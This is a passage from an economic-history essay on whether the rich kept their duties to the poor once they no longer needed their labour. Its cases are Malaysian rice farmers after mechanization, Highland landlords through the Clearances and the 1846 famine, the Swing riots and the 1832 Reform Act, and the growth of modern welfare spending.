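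The meals, advances and gifts of rice that farmers gave workers lasted until the combines came, then mostly disappeared within about three years. These had helped farmers secure workers for the busiest weeks. A gift of rice after one harvest, for example, made the same people more likely to come to the next. Farmers stopped giving even to those who still harvested by hand, because they could now find replacements on the day they needed them. This evidence comes from a book by Popkin's main opponent, but it is close to what Popkin would have predicted.

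Some farmers may also have cut back on gifts because they felt poorer. A drought cancelled the irrigated crop of 1978 and halved farm incomes that year, and the price of rice had not risen since 1974 although costs had. But if a bad year were the only reason, one might expect farmers to have resumed the gifts later, and gifts remained extremely rare at the hand harvests Scott describes in 1979 and 1980.

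The help that survived went mainly to relatives and neighbours. Two-thirds of tenancies in Sedaka were still between kin, and 42 per cent of tenants rented land on easy terms from parents or grandparents. Couples often farmed a plot rent-free in their first year of marriage. Unrelated tenants paid an average of M$105 a relong to landlords in the village and M$129 to landlords elsewhere. Most unrelated tenants who could still pay after the harvest came from families that had rented the same land for over twenty years. A few farmers still gave the private tithe.

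These landlords no longer needed their tenants' labour for the harvest, so something else kept the rents low. Affection was surely part of the reason, and parents may also have expected care in old age. A landlord could not decently charge a cousin the full market rent, but the obligation did not guarantee the tenancy. Villagers accepted that he could take the land back to farm it himself or give it to his children.

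### How the rich explained themselves

Scott found that when the rich in Sedaka stopped helping the poor, they mostly accepted that they had a duty to help but denied that it applied, saying that a particular neighbour was not really poor or did not deserve help. This was more common than claiming, much as Edmund Burke did in 1795, that they had never owed the poor anything. Rich and poor shared much the same values but quarrelled over facts, such as who was rich, how poor someone really was, who was stingy and who shirked work.

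This allowed a farmer to keep his rice without giving up his beliefs. If he could persuade himself that Karim was idle, he broke no obligation by giving him nothing. The combines may have made that easier, because they left people like Karim with less to do at harvest time. Karim seems to have felt this too. He told Scott, who was sweating after pounding rice, "If it weren't for the machines, I'd be working and sweating just like you."

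Richer and poorer villagers also explained lost land differently. When a tenant lost his plot in the early years of double-cropping, better-off villagers typically said that the tenant had quarrelled with the landlord or no longer wanted to farm it. Poorer villagers were more likely to say that the landlord had demanded the rent in advance and the tenant could not raise it. Each explanation could be true of some tenants, but the first placed no blame on the landlord.

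The poor also gained from their version, which described the past as generous and the rich as mean, just as English writers had always placed the kindly squire in the previous generation. Scott knew this and wrote that every story in the village had at least two sides. Except for formal speeches by outsiders, he used no tape recorder and relied on notes made during or just after conversations. In his last two months he presented his findings to most of the villagers and changed his analysis in response to their criticisms, although their comments often reflected their class. Horii's survey independently supports the account of rents and land, but no similar record of gifts exists from the 1960s. Evidence from one village of seventy households also cannot show how rich farmers behaved elsewhere in Malaysia, though officials and other researchers reported similar changes in land tenure and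 machinery across the region.

### Speed, substitutes and belief

Sedaka mechanized much faster than the American South. Combines went from harvesting 15 per cent of its land to over 80 per cent in about three years, while machine harvesting in the Delta took fourteen years to go from a tenth to nine-tenths. A Delta planter who felt uneasy about dismissing people could wait for them to leave. In Sedaka, nearly all the families the machines replaced were still there, and they had just used the gains from the good years to rebuild their houses and buy bicycles.

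Government aid took the place of private aid, but in different forms. In the South, federal programmes eventually gave money to people who had neither land nor work. In Malaysia, the government gave farmers free fertiliser from 1979 and raised the price of rice by 30 per cent in late 1980, after thousands of growers had demonstrated in the state capital that January. This helped people in proportion to the rice they sold, so it did nothing for labourers who had to buy their rice. It also gave landlords another reason to take back land from tenants.

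For the poor of Sedaka, the main substitute was work in the cities. Most married men who went could save M$200 or more in a month or two on building sites, roughly what Karim had lost in a season. But only people who were fit enough could do this work. One small tenant said, with some exaggeration, that "the only ones remaining were those who were not up to the work". Those who stayed behind included the people with the least to offer an employer, and the rich had mostly stopped giving gifts.

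The evidence from the Delta and Sedaka does not show that the rich stopped believing in the duty before they stopped acting on it. Delta planters in 1954 were still assuring visitors that they had displaced nobody, which suggests that they thought displacing people was wrong, or at least that others would think so. There is no similar evidence of what they believed ten years later. The sequence is clearer in Sedaka, where farmers stopped giving within a few years but still agreed with the poor about how a decent man behaves. In England, Adam Smith's doctrine came before the gentry changed their behaviour, but Sedaka's farmers changed theirs without any such doctrine. They presumably cared what the poor said about them, since they replied, but not enough to resume the gifts of rice.

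## Highland chiefs after they stopped needing fighting men

Unlike cotton planters and Sedaka's farmers, who stopped needing their workers once, the landlords of the Scottish Highlands went through this change twice. As clan chiefs, they had needed fighting men until the government suppressed private armies after 1746. They then needed people as army recruits and as workers who burned seaweed, but most of that demand had gone by the late 1820s. If landlords looked after people only when they needed them, we would expect them to have tried to keep people while the demand lasted and to get rid of them afterwards.

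### Land for service

A clan was a group of people who owed allegiance to one chief and believed they shared an ancestor. It was also a way of holding land, as *The making of the crofting community, 1746-1930* (Hunter, 1974) describes. The chief let most of his land at nominal rents to tacksmen, who were usually his relatives and brought him soldiers in return. The tacksmen sublet to small farmers, who fought under them. MacDonnell of Keppoch said his rent-roll consisted of five hundred fighting men. Before 1746 the government could not enforce the law in much of the Highlands, so clan members relied on their chief for protection. They also expected him to help those who fell into poverty or could not pay their dues.

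Clansmen believed they had a customary right to live on clan land, known in Gaelic as dùthchas, but Scots law never recognised it. According to *Dùthchas*, a study that draws on Gaelic poetry, the word's meaning changed. Poets of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries mostly used it when praising chiefs, to set out what the people expected of them, and a chief who fell short was not a rightful leader. During the nineteenth-century evictions, poets used it to mean an inalienable right that belonged to the tenants. The older meaning may have protected people better while chiefs still had to fear losing their followers.

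Life under this system was hard for clansmen. Devine (1987) describes the region before 1750 as very poor and often short of food. Some chiefs were also poor patrons. In the late seventeenth century the harper Roderick Morrison mocked a MacLeod chief who spent the price of a bullock on a pair of stockings and then levied cattle from his tenants to pay his debts. Hunter writes that in the 1730s two Skye chiefs sold some of their own clansmen into slavery. The dukes of Argyll had already begun to let land to the highest bidder, but even they had to consider their military security. Most chiefs lacked the dukes' power outside the Highlands and could not risk alienating their tacksmen.

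### What changed after 1746

In April 1746 a government army defeated the Jacobites, supporters of the exiled Stuart kings, at Culloden. Parliament then disarmed the clans and abolished the chiefs' powers as judges. A Highlander wrote in 1774 that a chief's grandeur no longer depended on his followers, and that "the number and weight of their Guineas only are put in the scale".

Devine points out that major changes to farming began only about two decades after Culloden. He attributes the timing mainly to the market rather than to lingering loyalty. Demand from the growing towns of the south for cattle, wool and other Highland goods grew enormously in the last quarter of the eighteenth century. Until then, a chief had little need for his clansmen as soldiers but also little to gain by removing them. Rents were easier to change, and some landlords raised them sooner. A government agent complained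 as early as 1750 that certain lairds had "screwed their Rents to an extravagant Height".

In 1769, the MacLeod estate on Skye stopped allotting farms to tacksmen by custom and advertised them in the Edinburgh newspapers, according to Clan MacLeod's *MacLeod Parliament 2026 oraid* (2026). The estate planned to raise its rents by two thirds, from £2,595 to £4,316 a year.

The tacksmen lost their position first, which fits a material explanation, because their main job had been to supply soldiers. Many emigrated to America in the 1770s, resentful at losing farms they had considered almost their inheritance. Their subtenants do not seem to have missed them much, judging by a Gaelic saying that a tenancy was bad but a subtenancy was the devil's work. But ordinary tenants were as disappointed in the chiefs as the tacksmen were. The poet John MacCodrum complained in the 1760s of men so mean that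 they would geld a louse if it raised the price by a farthing.

### Recruits and sheep

Landlords soon found that they could still profit from raising soldiers, now for the British army. Dziennik's *The Fatal Land* (2015) estimates that more than 12,000 Highlanders served in the American colonies in the middle and later eighteenth century. MacKillop's *More Fruitful Than the Soil* argues that this recruiting was a commercial activity and more than a remnant of clanship.

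Recruiting also gave tenants some leverage. Landlords raised regiments by promising land to men who enlisted, or to their families. MacKillop's thesis, *Military recruiting in the Scottish Highlands 1739-1815*, treats pressure from tenants during recruiting as an important cause of changes in how people held land, including the decline of the tacksmen. Some men presumably enlisted because they feared losing their farms. Even so, a family that had sent a son to the army had a much more recent claim to land than any based on ancient custom. Devine suggests this helps explain why people on several estates still believed after 1800 that they had earned secure possession of their land.

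Sheep farming gave landlords a reason to keep fewer people on their land. Southern breeds reached Perthshire in the 1760s and spread north as the price of wool rose. James Loch, who managed the Sutherland family's estates, claimed that these sheep let a landlord charge four times the old rent. Sutherland had about 15,000 sheep in 1811 and 130,000 in 1820. The usual rule was one shepherd to 600 sheep, so even the larger number needed only about 217 shepherds. Between about 1810 and 1825 the Sutherland estate moved an estimated 8,000 to 9,000 people out of the inland valleys.

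These removals were part of the Highland Clearances, evictions that took place mainly between about 1760 and 1860. At this stage landlords usually moved people elsewhere on the same estate. The Sutherland family settled them on the coast and expected them to fish or work in small industries. Landlords further west and in the Hebrides had more profitable work for them.

### Seaweed and the price of leaving

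Kelp was the alkaline ash of seaweed, which manufacturers used to make soap and glass. Each summer, workers cut the seaweed from the shore, dried it and burned it in stone kilns. Wars on the Continent cut off the main foreign substitute, and the price of kelp rose from about £2 or £3 a ton in the mid-eighteenth century to more than £20 in 1810. Between 1807 and 1809, the chief of Clanranald made an average of £9,454 a year from kelp, while his land brought in less than £6,000.

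Hunter estimates that the kelp industry needed as many as 10,000 families, and Devine puts the number at 25,000 to 30,000 people by 1815. To get these workers, landlords broke up the old shared farms into crofts, smallholdings that each tenant rented directly from the estate. Hunter argues that landlords deliberately made the crofts too small to live on, so that the crofters would have to make kelp. One writer of the time thought a crofter needed 200 days of other work a year to keep his family out of destitution.

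Kelp workers were therefore extremely valuable, but according to Hebridean Connections' *Hebridean Kelpers*, they usually earned £2 to £3 a ton, and this rate did not rise with the price of kelp. A landlord controlled both the shore and the croft, so a worker who wanted better terms had little choice but to leave the estate.

A local sheriff counted 5,391 emigrants leaving the Highlands on 23 ships between 1801 and 1803. Alarmed landlords lobbied the government, and in June 1803 Parliament passed the Passenger Vessels Act. The Act required ships to provide more space and food for each passenger, which made the crossing safer but much more expensive. Some supporters may have cared about conditions on board, but a writer on emigration noticed that many gentlemen with kelp shores had an interest in keeping wages down and considered a crowded population an advantage.

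The table shows how much the landlord had left from a ton of kelp if he paid his workers £3, before shipping and other costs.

| Date | Approximate price per ton | Left after wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1790s | £10 | £7 |
| 1810 | £20 | £17 |
| 1823 | £9 | £6 |
| 1827–28 | £3 to £4 | £0 to £1 |

The price of kelp fell because peace reopened foreign trade, the government cut import and salt duties, and chemists found a cheaper way to make soda. The Past, a history magazine, reports that even the best kelp sold for only £3 a ton by 1827. Fishing and cattle prices were also doing badly. But the population of the western Highlands and islands was still growing, and landlords who had recently tried to stop their tenants from emigrating began to describe them as "redundant".

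The landlords' policy changed within about a generation. After about 1820 they more often tried to expel people, and from about 1840 they largely gave up resettling them. Many offered the tenants they evicted a paid passage to North America or Australia. On the whole, landlords' treatment of tenants closely followed the demand for labour, as a material explanation would predict. Even when they wanted to keep people, they did so by making it harder to leave, which is difficult to attribute to a sense of duty.

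Fear of resistance did little to restrain the chiefs. Most small tenants had no lease and held their land from year to year, and subtenants had even less security. A landlord needed only a writ from the local court to remove them. The historian Eric Richards found 40 cases of resistance to eviction between 1800 and 1853. Crowds humiliated the officers who brought the papers, and sometimes drove off the sheriff, but they usually gave way when they heard that soldiers were coming.

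Some landlords tried to keep their tenants. The Mackenzies of Gairloch, an old clan family, reportedly refused to evict anyone even though their estate was losing money. *Debating the Highland Clearances* (Richards, 2007) describes how a third of the people of St Kilda, a remote island group, decided to emigrate to Australia in 1853. Their landlord went with them as far as Glasgow, begged them to stay and wept when they left. He may also have been worried about his rents, but that seems unlikely to explain his tears.

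### The potato famine

The potato blight of 1846 tested landlords when most of their tenants were of little economic use to them. Potatoes had become the main food of the crofting districts because an acre of potatoes could feed more people than an acre of oats. The crop failed across about three quarters of these districts, putting up to 200,000 people at risk.

The death rate rose that winter but returned to normal in 1847. In Ireland, according to Gray's *The triumph of dogma ideology and famine relief*, more than a million people died in five years, out of a population of about eight million. If the same proportion of the Highlanders at risk had died, the toll would have been about 25,000.

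Landlords deserve part of the credit. Sir James Matheson, who had made a fortune trading in the Far East and had recently bought the island of Lewis, spent £33,000 in three years to support his tenants. Norman MacLeod of Dunvegan, a hereditary chief on Skye, bought food for people who had none until he ran out of money. University of Edinburgh's *Memoirs shed light on Irish famine* describes the diaries of Elizabeth Grant, who grew up on a Highland estate and lived on her own estate in Ireland during the famine. She noted that much of the relief in the Highlands was organised by landlords keen to protect their tenants. She belonged to the landowning class, but she was comparing landlords in two countries she knew well.

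Some landlords acted under government pressure. Sir Charles Trevelyan, the senior Treasury official responsible for relief, wrote in September 1846 that the people could not "under any circumstances, be allowed to starve". The government refused to subsidise landlords directly, because it thought they were responsible for their tenants. Relief officers toured the estates by naval steamer and pressed owners who were doing too little. They threatened to recover the cost of any government aid, if necessary by selling part of the estate. Colonel John Gordon of Cluny, who owned Barra and South Uist and was one of the richest men in Scotland, at first did so little that the government had to send grain to his islands. By mid-1847 a senior officer conceded that Gordon had improved.

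The government also offered landlords loans for drainage work that would employ hungry tenants. Citing Devine, Arnaud (2022) reports in *Famine, relief and resistance* that few landlords took the loans, and that those who did mostly used them to settle rent arrears. On those estates, some of what looked like aid to tenants probably ended up with the landlord.

Charity paid for much of the rest. From February 1847 a Central Board ran relief with a fund that eventually reached £209,376. By comparison, Matheson's £33,000 looks very generous for one man. The Board usually made people work for their food. At first a man received a pound and a half of meal a day, and women and children received less. Later the Board often paid half the cost of works on the estates of landlords who employed their tenants and took responsibility for feeding them.

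Landlords alone therefore cannot explain why so few Highlanders starved. The crisis was much smaller than Ireland's, the Lowlands were close and prosperous, and the Free Church found work on the railways for more than 3,000 men. But a landlord's sense of duty probably mattered most to his tenants in the first months, before the Central Board existed. The Free Church was then the only body organising large-scale charity, and many tenants depended on whatever their landlord chose to give.

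### Why relief turned into removal

The Scottish poor law gave unemployed people who were fit for work no right to relief, and landlords worried that the government would change this and make their estates pay. A planter could dismiss a cotton picker he no longer needed without further responsibility for him, but a Highland landlord who kept his poorest crofters might have to feed them whenever the potatoes failed. When the public took his obligation to the people on his land more seriously, he stood to save more by having fewer of them.

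In the terms of the earlier model of patron and client, a crofter's net value to some landlords had fallen below zero, so it made sense for them to pay him to leave. Devine estimates that landlords or charities helped about 16,000 people to emigrate between 1846 and 1856. That is roughly a tenth of the crofting region's population in 1841. The region lost about a third of its people between the early 1840s and the late 1850s, so many others must have left without this help. In 1848–49 Sir Edward Pine Coffin, the government's senior relief officer, was already alarmed by the number of evictions.

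The landlords who paid for relief often later paid for emigration. Matheson offered the people of Lewis free passage to Canada, clothing, and food for their first week there. His managers also reminded them that they owed rent and that he could evict them. Tenants who had lived on credit through several failed harvests had little power to refuse. A witness said in the 1880s that some people called the emigration voluntary, but that there had been "a great deal of forcing".

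Some landlords helped emigrants much more than others. The second duke of Sutherland effectively forbade his managers to evict people to make them emigrate, and gave money to emigrants who had too little of their own. Gordon shipped about 1,700 people to Quebec in 1851, so late in the year that they arrived just before winter. Some of the children had no clothes, so the captain's wife spent the voyage making clothes for them from bread bags and old canvas. The Canadian authorities had to spend £670 to send the passengers on to places where they might find work.

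### Old families and new owners

The main cases give only limited support to the idea that hereditary chiefs felt more obligation than men who had bought their estates.

| Landlord | How he got the estate | Relief during the famine | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacLeod of Dunvegan | Inherited | Bought food until his money ran out | Went to work in London |
| Duke of Sutherland | Inherited | Supported his tenants | Paid for emigration without eviction |
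| Matheson | Bought | £33,000 in three years | Paid for emigration and put pressure on people in arrears |
| Gordon of Cluny | Bought | Little until the government pressed him | Evictions and mass emigration |

Wealth seems to have mattered at least as much as ancestry. Matheson and the duke could afford to be generous, and relief was reportedly a matter of pride for both. Matheson had never needed the people of Lewis as soldiers and arrived after the kelp trade had collapsed, so his relief cannot have been a habit left over from needing soldiers or kelp workers. But wealth did not guarantee generosity. Gordon, who died in 1858 worth about £2 million, had by his own account given £1,000 to the relief committee and spent nearly £2,300 on relief in Barra before the evictions of 1850.

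MacLeod is the best evidence that a chief's old sense of duty could outlast his need for fighting men. Hunter thinks historians have wildly exaggerated the paternalism of Highland landlords and that it was usually a cover for self-interest, but he makes an exception for MacLeod's conduct in the famine. By the spring of 1847 MacLeod had to put all the property he could up for sale and take a job in London, though according to Clan MacLeod's genealogy, expensive work on his castle and failed farming ventures also helped to ruin him.

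A chief who spent too much on his people could lose the power to help them. Other old families lost their estates for less creditable reasons. The MacNeills of Barra raised their crofters' rents to cover losses from a kelp works and went bankrupt anyway. Their trustees seized most of the islanders' animals for unpaid rent, and the island eventually passed to Gordon. Miller, a geologist and journalist who knew the Highlands, wrote in *Essays* that old Highland families had lost their land because the kelp industry collapsed. In such places the old obligation could end even if the chief still felt it, because the land went to a buyer with no history among the tenants.

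### How long the duty outlasted the need

On most estates, the landlords' sense of obligation did not make much difference for long. Within four years of Culloden, some were demanding more from their tenants, and most of those who waited until the 1760s had no better use for the land before then. Landlords in the west largely stopped resettling people about thirteen years after kelp failed. Some were probably reluctant to evict, but crofters still paid some rent and emigration cost money, so duty cannot explain the whole delay.

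The relief of 1846–47 is the clearest case of landlords paying for people they no longer needed, about twenty years after the price of kelp had collapsed. It gave tenants food in the worst winter and gave some of them a few more years on the land, but it did not give them security. On Lewis, Matheson made further advances of meal and seed in only six of the next thirty years, worth £4,213 in all, and he expected his tenants to repay them.

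Tenants kept believing in the obligation for much longer. According to one traveller, by about 1800 people in general despised the landlords they had once almost adored, but they did not give up their claim to the land. Crofters were still making that claim in the 1880s, when hardly anyone alive could remember a landlord who had needed them to fight.

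## How the claims of the poor moved from custom to votes and law

Parliament finally gave the crofters security of tenure. Many of them gained the vote in 1884, and the next year they helped to elect several MPs who had campaigned for them. An Act of 1886 let crofters stay on their land as long as they paid the rent and met certain conditions, and it set up a commission to set fair rents. Chiefs had recognised a similar claim while they needed fighting men, but the Act bound landlords who no longer had that need. Further south, the move from custom to law had begun much earlier, with quarrels over wages.

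### From the price of bread to the price of labour

According to *The Moral Economy of the English Crowd in the Eighteenth Century*, English working people were quickest to act over prices in the eighteenth century and fought mainly over wages in the nineteenth. The change was gradual. In 1812 food riots overlapped with Luddism, the breaking of textile machines. In 1816 farm labourers in East Anglia set prices in the old way but also demanded a minimum wage. Wheat became cheaper after the wars with France, and northern townspeople turned from fighting grain dealers to fighting the Corn Laws, which restricted imports of foreign grain. Food riots lasted longer in the south-west, where Exeter had one as late as 1867.

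Thompson thought people felt strong in the market-place because so many of them gathered there. They lost that advantage as they bought more of their food in shops, but mills and mines brought them together again, where they faced an employer instead of a farmer.

Some weavers had made this move long before. In the pay dispute that Adrian Randall studied, the Gloucestershire weavers appealed to custom and old statutes. According to Thompson, they also pressed the gentry to arbitrate and used "rough music", a noisy public mockery, to punish people who broke the trade's rules. In 1756 Parliament gave magistrates power to set the weavers' piece rates, but the employers resisted and Parliament withdrew the power a year later.

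A more general law, a statute of 1563, lasted until the end of the wars. It allowed magistrates to set wages and required a seven-year apprenticeship in many trades. Few magistrates still set wages by 1800, but workers had begun to use the statute against employers. Parliament repealed the wage clauses in 1813 and the apprenticeship clauses in 1814, although some 300,000 people had reportedly petitioned in favour of apprenticeship and only about 2,000 against it. Workers could still appeal to custom, but they could no longer cite the statute before a magistrate. Until 1824 the law also banned most trade unions, so many of them met in secret and bound their members by oath.

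Other people tried to provide for themselves instead of relying on the duty of the rich. At Hull in 1795, poor inhabitants raised money for a flour mill of their own so they would not depend on the millers. Thompson traced the crowd's ideas through such co-operative mills to the followers of Robert Owen, a factory owner who became a socialist, and later to the Co-operative Wholesale Society. A co-operative did not have to persuade or frighten anyone into selling cheaply, but it did little for people too poor to join.

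The Chartists, who from 1838 demanded the vote for all men, wanted power over the laws. Bronterre O'Brien, who had contrasted moral with political economy in 1837, became one of their leading writers. The historian William Reddy has argued that something like a moral economy will appear wherever industrial capitalism spreads, and Thompson saw the British miners' strike of 1984 as a late example. Using the term this broadly hides an important difference in how people enforced their claims, since food rioters needed only a farmer with grain to sell, while strikers need an employer who depends on their work.

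### Threshing machines and Captain Swing

Farm labourers in 1830 had no votes and no union, and farmers had less and less winter work for them. For much of the winter they relied on threshing, beating grain loose from the husk with a flail, which provided up to half of their winter income. A landowner near Canterbury reckoned that in one parish without threshing machines, at least fifteen men could find threshing work until May. A horse-driven machine multiplied each worker's output by about five, and a water-driven one by about ten. Farmers also increasingly hired workers only by the week.

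In the summer of 1830, labourers in Kent began breaking threshing machines. The riots spread along the roads through southern and eastern England, with more than 3,000 incidents by 1832. Crowds burned haystacks and demanded higher wages, and farmers and parsons received threatening letters signed by a fictitious "Captain Swing". The only person known to have died in the riots was a rioter. The courts sentenced 252 people to death, of whom 19 were hanged, and sent 481 to Australia.

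In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines caused the unrest. They searched 118,758 issues of regional newspapers for advertisements mentioning the machines, and added those recorded in farming surveys. Riots broke out in 26.1 per cent of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 per cent of those without one. After they controlled for population, occupations and distance from the first riots, each extra machine was associated with between 0.35 and 0.39 more riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish.

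This comparison could understate the effect, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil to estimate it. Wheat was the only grain worth threshing by machine, and it was hard to grow on Britain's heavy clay, so parishes with less clay had more machines for reasons unrelated to fear of riots. By this method, each recorded machine caused about 6.5 riots.

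That looks far too high because the newspapers missed most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of these had advertisements for one. If advertisements recorded about one machine in nine everywhere, the effect per actual machine falls to about 0.7 riots. This rough correction makes the result easier to believe.

Soil is also an imperfect test because it affected how much wheat people grew, and labourers on wheat farms may have been angrier for other reasons, such as long spells without work in winter. Caprettini and Voth found that parishes with lighter soils had not been more violent before 1830. But they had only 679 earlier incidents, spread over about seventy years and nearly 10,000 parishes, so they could have missed a real difference.

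They also found that machines had about a third as much effect in the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns as in the other half. The effect was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which labourers used to keep a cow or a few sheep. Both findings rest on simple correlations, because the soil method is too weak to use on half the sample. The finding about towns is still plausible, since labourers near them could presumably leave for other work and so had less reason to fight their employers.

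Many farmers promised higher wages in 1830, then went back on their word once the danger had passed. The machines may have returned more slowly. In an earlier version of the study, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, adoption of new technology and patenting slowed for decades in areas that had rioted. The published article does not include this result, so it deserves less weight.

### Whether the riots won the Reform Act

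The riots may also have helped to change the constitution. At most 3 per cent of the English population could vote in 1830, and large towns such as Manchester had no MPs. In November Earl Grey formed a new government. He led the Whigs, the party that favoured limited reform. The government's reform bill passed an early vote in the House of Commons by 302 to 301 on 22 March 1831. Grey then called an election, which became in effect a referendum on the bill.

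Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the Swing riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. They then used three methods to test whether voters near more riots had turned towards the Whigs and their Radical allies, whose average share of seats rose from 42.9 per cent in 1830 to 56.6 per cent in 1831.

| Method | Estimated effect on the Whig share |
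|---|---|
| Compare constituencies, allowing for past Whig support and local conditions | 0.47 points per nearby riot |
| Match places that had two or more riots with similar places that had one or none | About 14 points in places with two or more |
| Use travel distance from Sevenoaks in Kent, where the riots began | 2.5 points per nearby riot |

Aidt and Franck wrote that the first estimate explains about half of the Whigs' gain. By their own figures, though, the riots raised the Whig share from 42.9 to 48.1 per cent, which is nearer two-fifths of the gain. The third estimate seems too large. With an average of 9.5 riots near each constituency, it implies a gain of 24 points, but the Whigs gained less than 14. It would also mean that, without the riots, the Whigs would have lost seats during a popular campaign for reform. Distance from Sevenoaks also predicts where riots happened only weakly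 once one allows for latitude and longitude.

The best evidence that the riots changed votes is that nearby riots did not predict how a constituency had voted in 1830, before most of the riots took place. Riots 50 to 75 kilometres away had no clear effect either, as one would expect if voters were reacting to burning haystacks they could see. Allowing for how harshly each county punished rioters did not change the result, which suggests that it was not caused by voters rewarding the Whigs for putting the riots down.

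MPs seem to have reacted differently from voters. Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, studied the vote of March 1831 and found that MPs were influenced by peaceful campaigning, mass support for reform and, especially if their counties stood to gain seats, expedience. Violence in towns influenced them somewhat, but rural violence did not. The two studies can both be right, since voters lived much closer to the rural violence than most MPs did. But together they suggest that the labourers affected one stage of a long process. The bill still had to get past the House of Lords and the king, and urban riots in May 1832 probably did more to achieve that.

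The labourers got nothing from the Reform Act, and many farm labourers could not vote until 1884. In towns, the Act gave the vote to men who occupied property worth £10 a year. It roughly doubled the electorate, which remained below about 6 per cent of the population. Aidt and Franck think that frightened voters wanted to satisfy the middle classes before they could side with the rioters. In 1834 the first Parliament elected under the new rules passed a poor law meant to force able-bodied people who needed relief into workhouses.

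### Why a promise might need a vote

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that a ruling class that fears revolt may not be able to prevent it by paying the poor, because the poor cannot rely on being paid once the danger has passed. The farmers who broke their promises in 1830 had the same credibility problem. The vote makes such promises believable because it lets people keep claiming their share in quiet years.

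In an example with invented numbers, revolt is possible only in some years, and in such a year it would be worth 30 to the poor, after all its costs. The rich can afford to pay the poor 10 in a year when revolt is possible, and they pay nothing in other years. As in the earlier model of patron and client, a benefit next year counts for 0.9 of the same benefit now. If q is the chance that revolt is possible in any later year, the payments are worth 10 + 90q to the poor.

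| Chance of danger in a later year | Value of payments without the vote | Do payments prevent revolt? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19 | No |
| 20% | 28 | No |
| 30% | 37 | Yes |
| 50% | 55 | Yes |

If a vote would let the poor secure 4 every year, it is worth 40 to them, and they have no reason to revolt in any of these cases. Surprisingly, the rich have to concede the vote where the poor are seldom dangerous. If the poor are dangerous most of the time, the rich have to keep paying anyway, so the poor can believe their promise to do so. This may help explain why Germany, with its well-organised socialist movement, set up social insurance decades before it had a government answerable to parliament.

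The theory depends on votes being harder to take back than money. They usually are, but black men in the American South gained the vote after the Civil War and had mostly lost it again by about 1900. The events of 1832 also fit the theory only loosely, because the people who rioted were not the people who got the vote. The theory has some wider support. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats of revolution led to reform in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa as well as in Britain.

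Rivalry within the elite explains some extensions of the vote better. The Whigs had wanted limited reform long before the Swing riots, partly because they expected the new voters to support them. In 1867 the Conservatives, who had helped to defeat a modest Liberal reform bill the year before, passed a bolder one of their own. The economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004) suggested that part of the elite also wanted reform for its own benefit, because politicians with more voters to please would have to offer public services such as clean water instead of favours to a few.

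Conviction also played a part. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, though nobody there feared that women would overthrow the government. Fear seems to best explain the timing of Britain's 1832 reform. It explains much less about whom Parliament chose to include, since the labourers who had done most to cause the fear had to wait another fifty years for the vote.

### People who will never work again

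A vote is most useful to people who can also strike, pay taxes or make trouble. Many very old or severely disabled people can do none of these, and some cannot vote either. Government spending on them has still grown greatly, which is hard to explain if the rich and powerful look after only those they need. The economic historian Peter Lindert calculated in *Growing Public* (2004) that in 1880 no government he studied spent much more than 1 per cent of national income on pensions, welfare, health and similar transfers. By 1930 Denmark spent about 3 per cent and Britain about 2 per cent. By 1980 several western European governments were spending more than 20 per cent.

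Lindert found that spending rose with voting rights, average income and the share of old people in the population. Later evidence from Brazil that votes matter comes close to an experiment. Brazilian voters used to write a candidate's name or number on a paper ballot, and many who could barely read spoiled theirs by mistake. In 1998, towns with more than 40,500 registered voters switched to machines that displayed the candidate's photograph. Fujiwara (2015) compared towns just above and just below that cut-off and found that the machines raised the share of valid votes by more than ten percentage points. As the machines spread, states spent more on public health care and fewer poorly educated mothers had underweight babies.

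But votes are neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for social transfers. By 1930, most white men in the United States had been able to vote for about a century, but the country spent only about 0.6 per cent of national income on them. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, answered to the emperor instead of parliament, yet he introduced old-age and disability insurance in 1889 while trying to crush the socialists. Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin (2004) compared countries between 1960 and 1990 and found that democracies did not spend more on pensions than dictatorships with similar incomes and population ages. Lindert's evidence comes mostly from the period when countries were first extending the vote, so voting may have mattered more for starting such programmes than for their later size.

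Britain's first state pensions show why it is hard to explain aid to the poor by the votes of its recipients alone. From January 1909 the government paid poor people over 70 up to five shillings a week, without requiring them to have contributed. Most of the first pensioners were women, who could not vote for Parliament until 1918. But many had sons who could vote and who would otherwise have had to help support them. Those sons also hoped to reach 70 themselves. They could therefore support pensions out of family feeling and self-interest, without much concern for strangers.

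Self-interest of this kind explains a good deal, because nearly everyone expects to grow old and any worker might have a disabling accident. In the early 1980s, the Reagan administration reviewed Americans on disability insurance and ended benefits for several hundred thousand of them. Newspapers reported on seriously ill people who had lost their income, judges restored many of the payments, and some governors refused to continue the reviews. In 1984 Congress voted unanimously to limit the government's power to end benefits for people whose health had not improved. Few of the people on disability insurance could have repaid the voters, but most voters had paid into the same insurance and might need it.

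Support for people disabled from birth is a better test of whether voters feel a duty to the poor, since no adult voter can become one of them. In the United States, those without a work record usually depend on a separate programme for poor people who are old, blind or disabled. In 2024 it paid a single person at most $943 a month from federal funds, while the average disabled worker on the insurance programme received about $1,540. It also denies help to a single person with more than $2,000 in countable savings, a limit that was unchanged for more than thirty years after 1989 while prices more than doubled. The insurance programme has no such limit. Voters evidently accept some duty to people whose position they will never share, but they pay them less than they pay disabled workers and have let inflation erode the savings limit.

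Parents are an important exception, because anyone may have a disabled child. Disabled children could not vote, strike or riot, but in 1971 an association of parents sued Pennsylvania, whose schools could legally turn away children with intellectual disabilities. The settlement gave these children a right to free public education, and in 1975 Congress extended a similar right to disabled children across the country. Their claim to schooling meets Charles Tilly's test for a moral economy, since others will back it.

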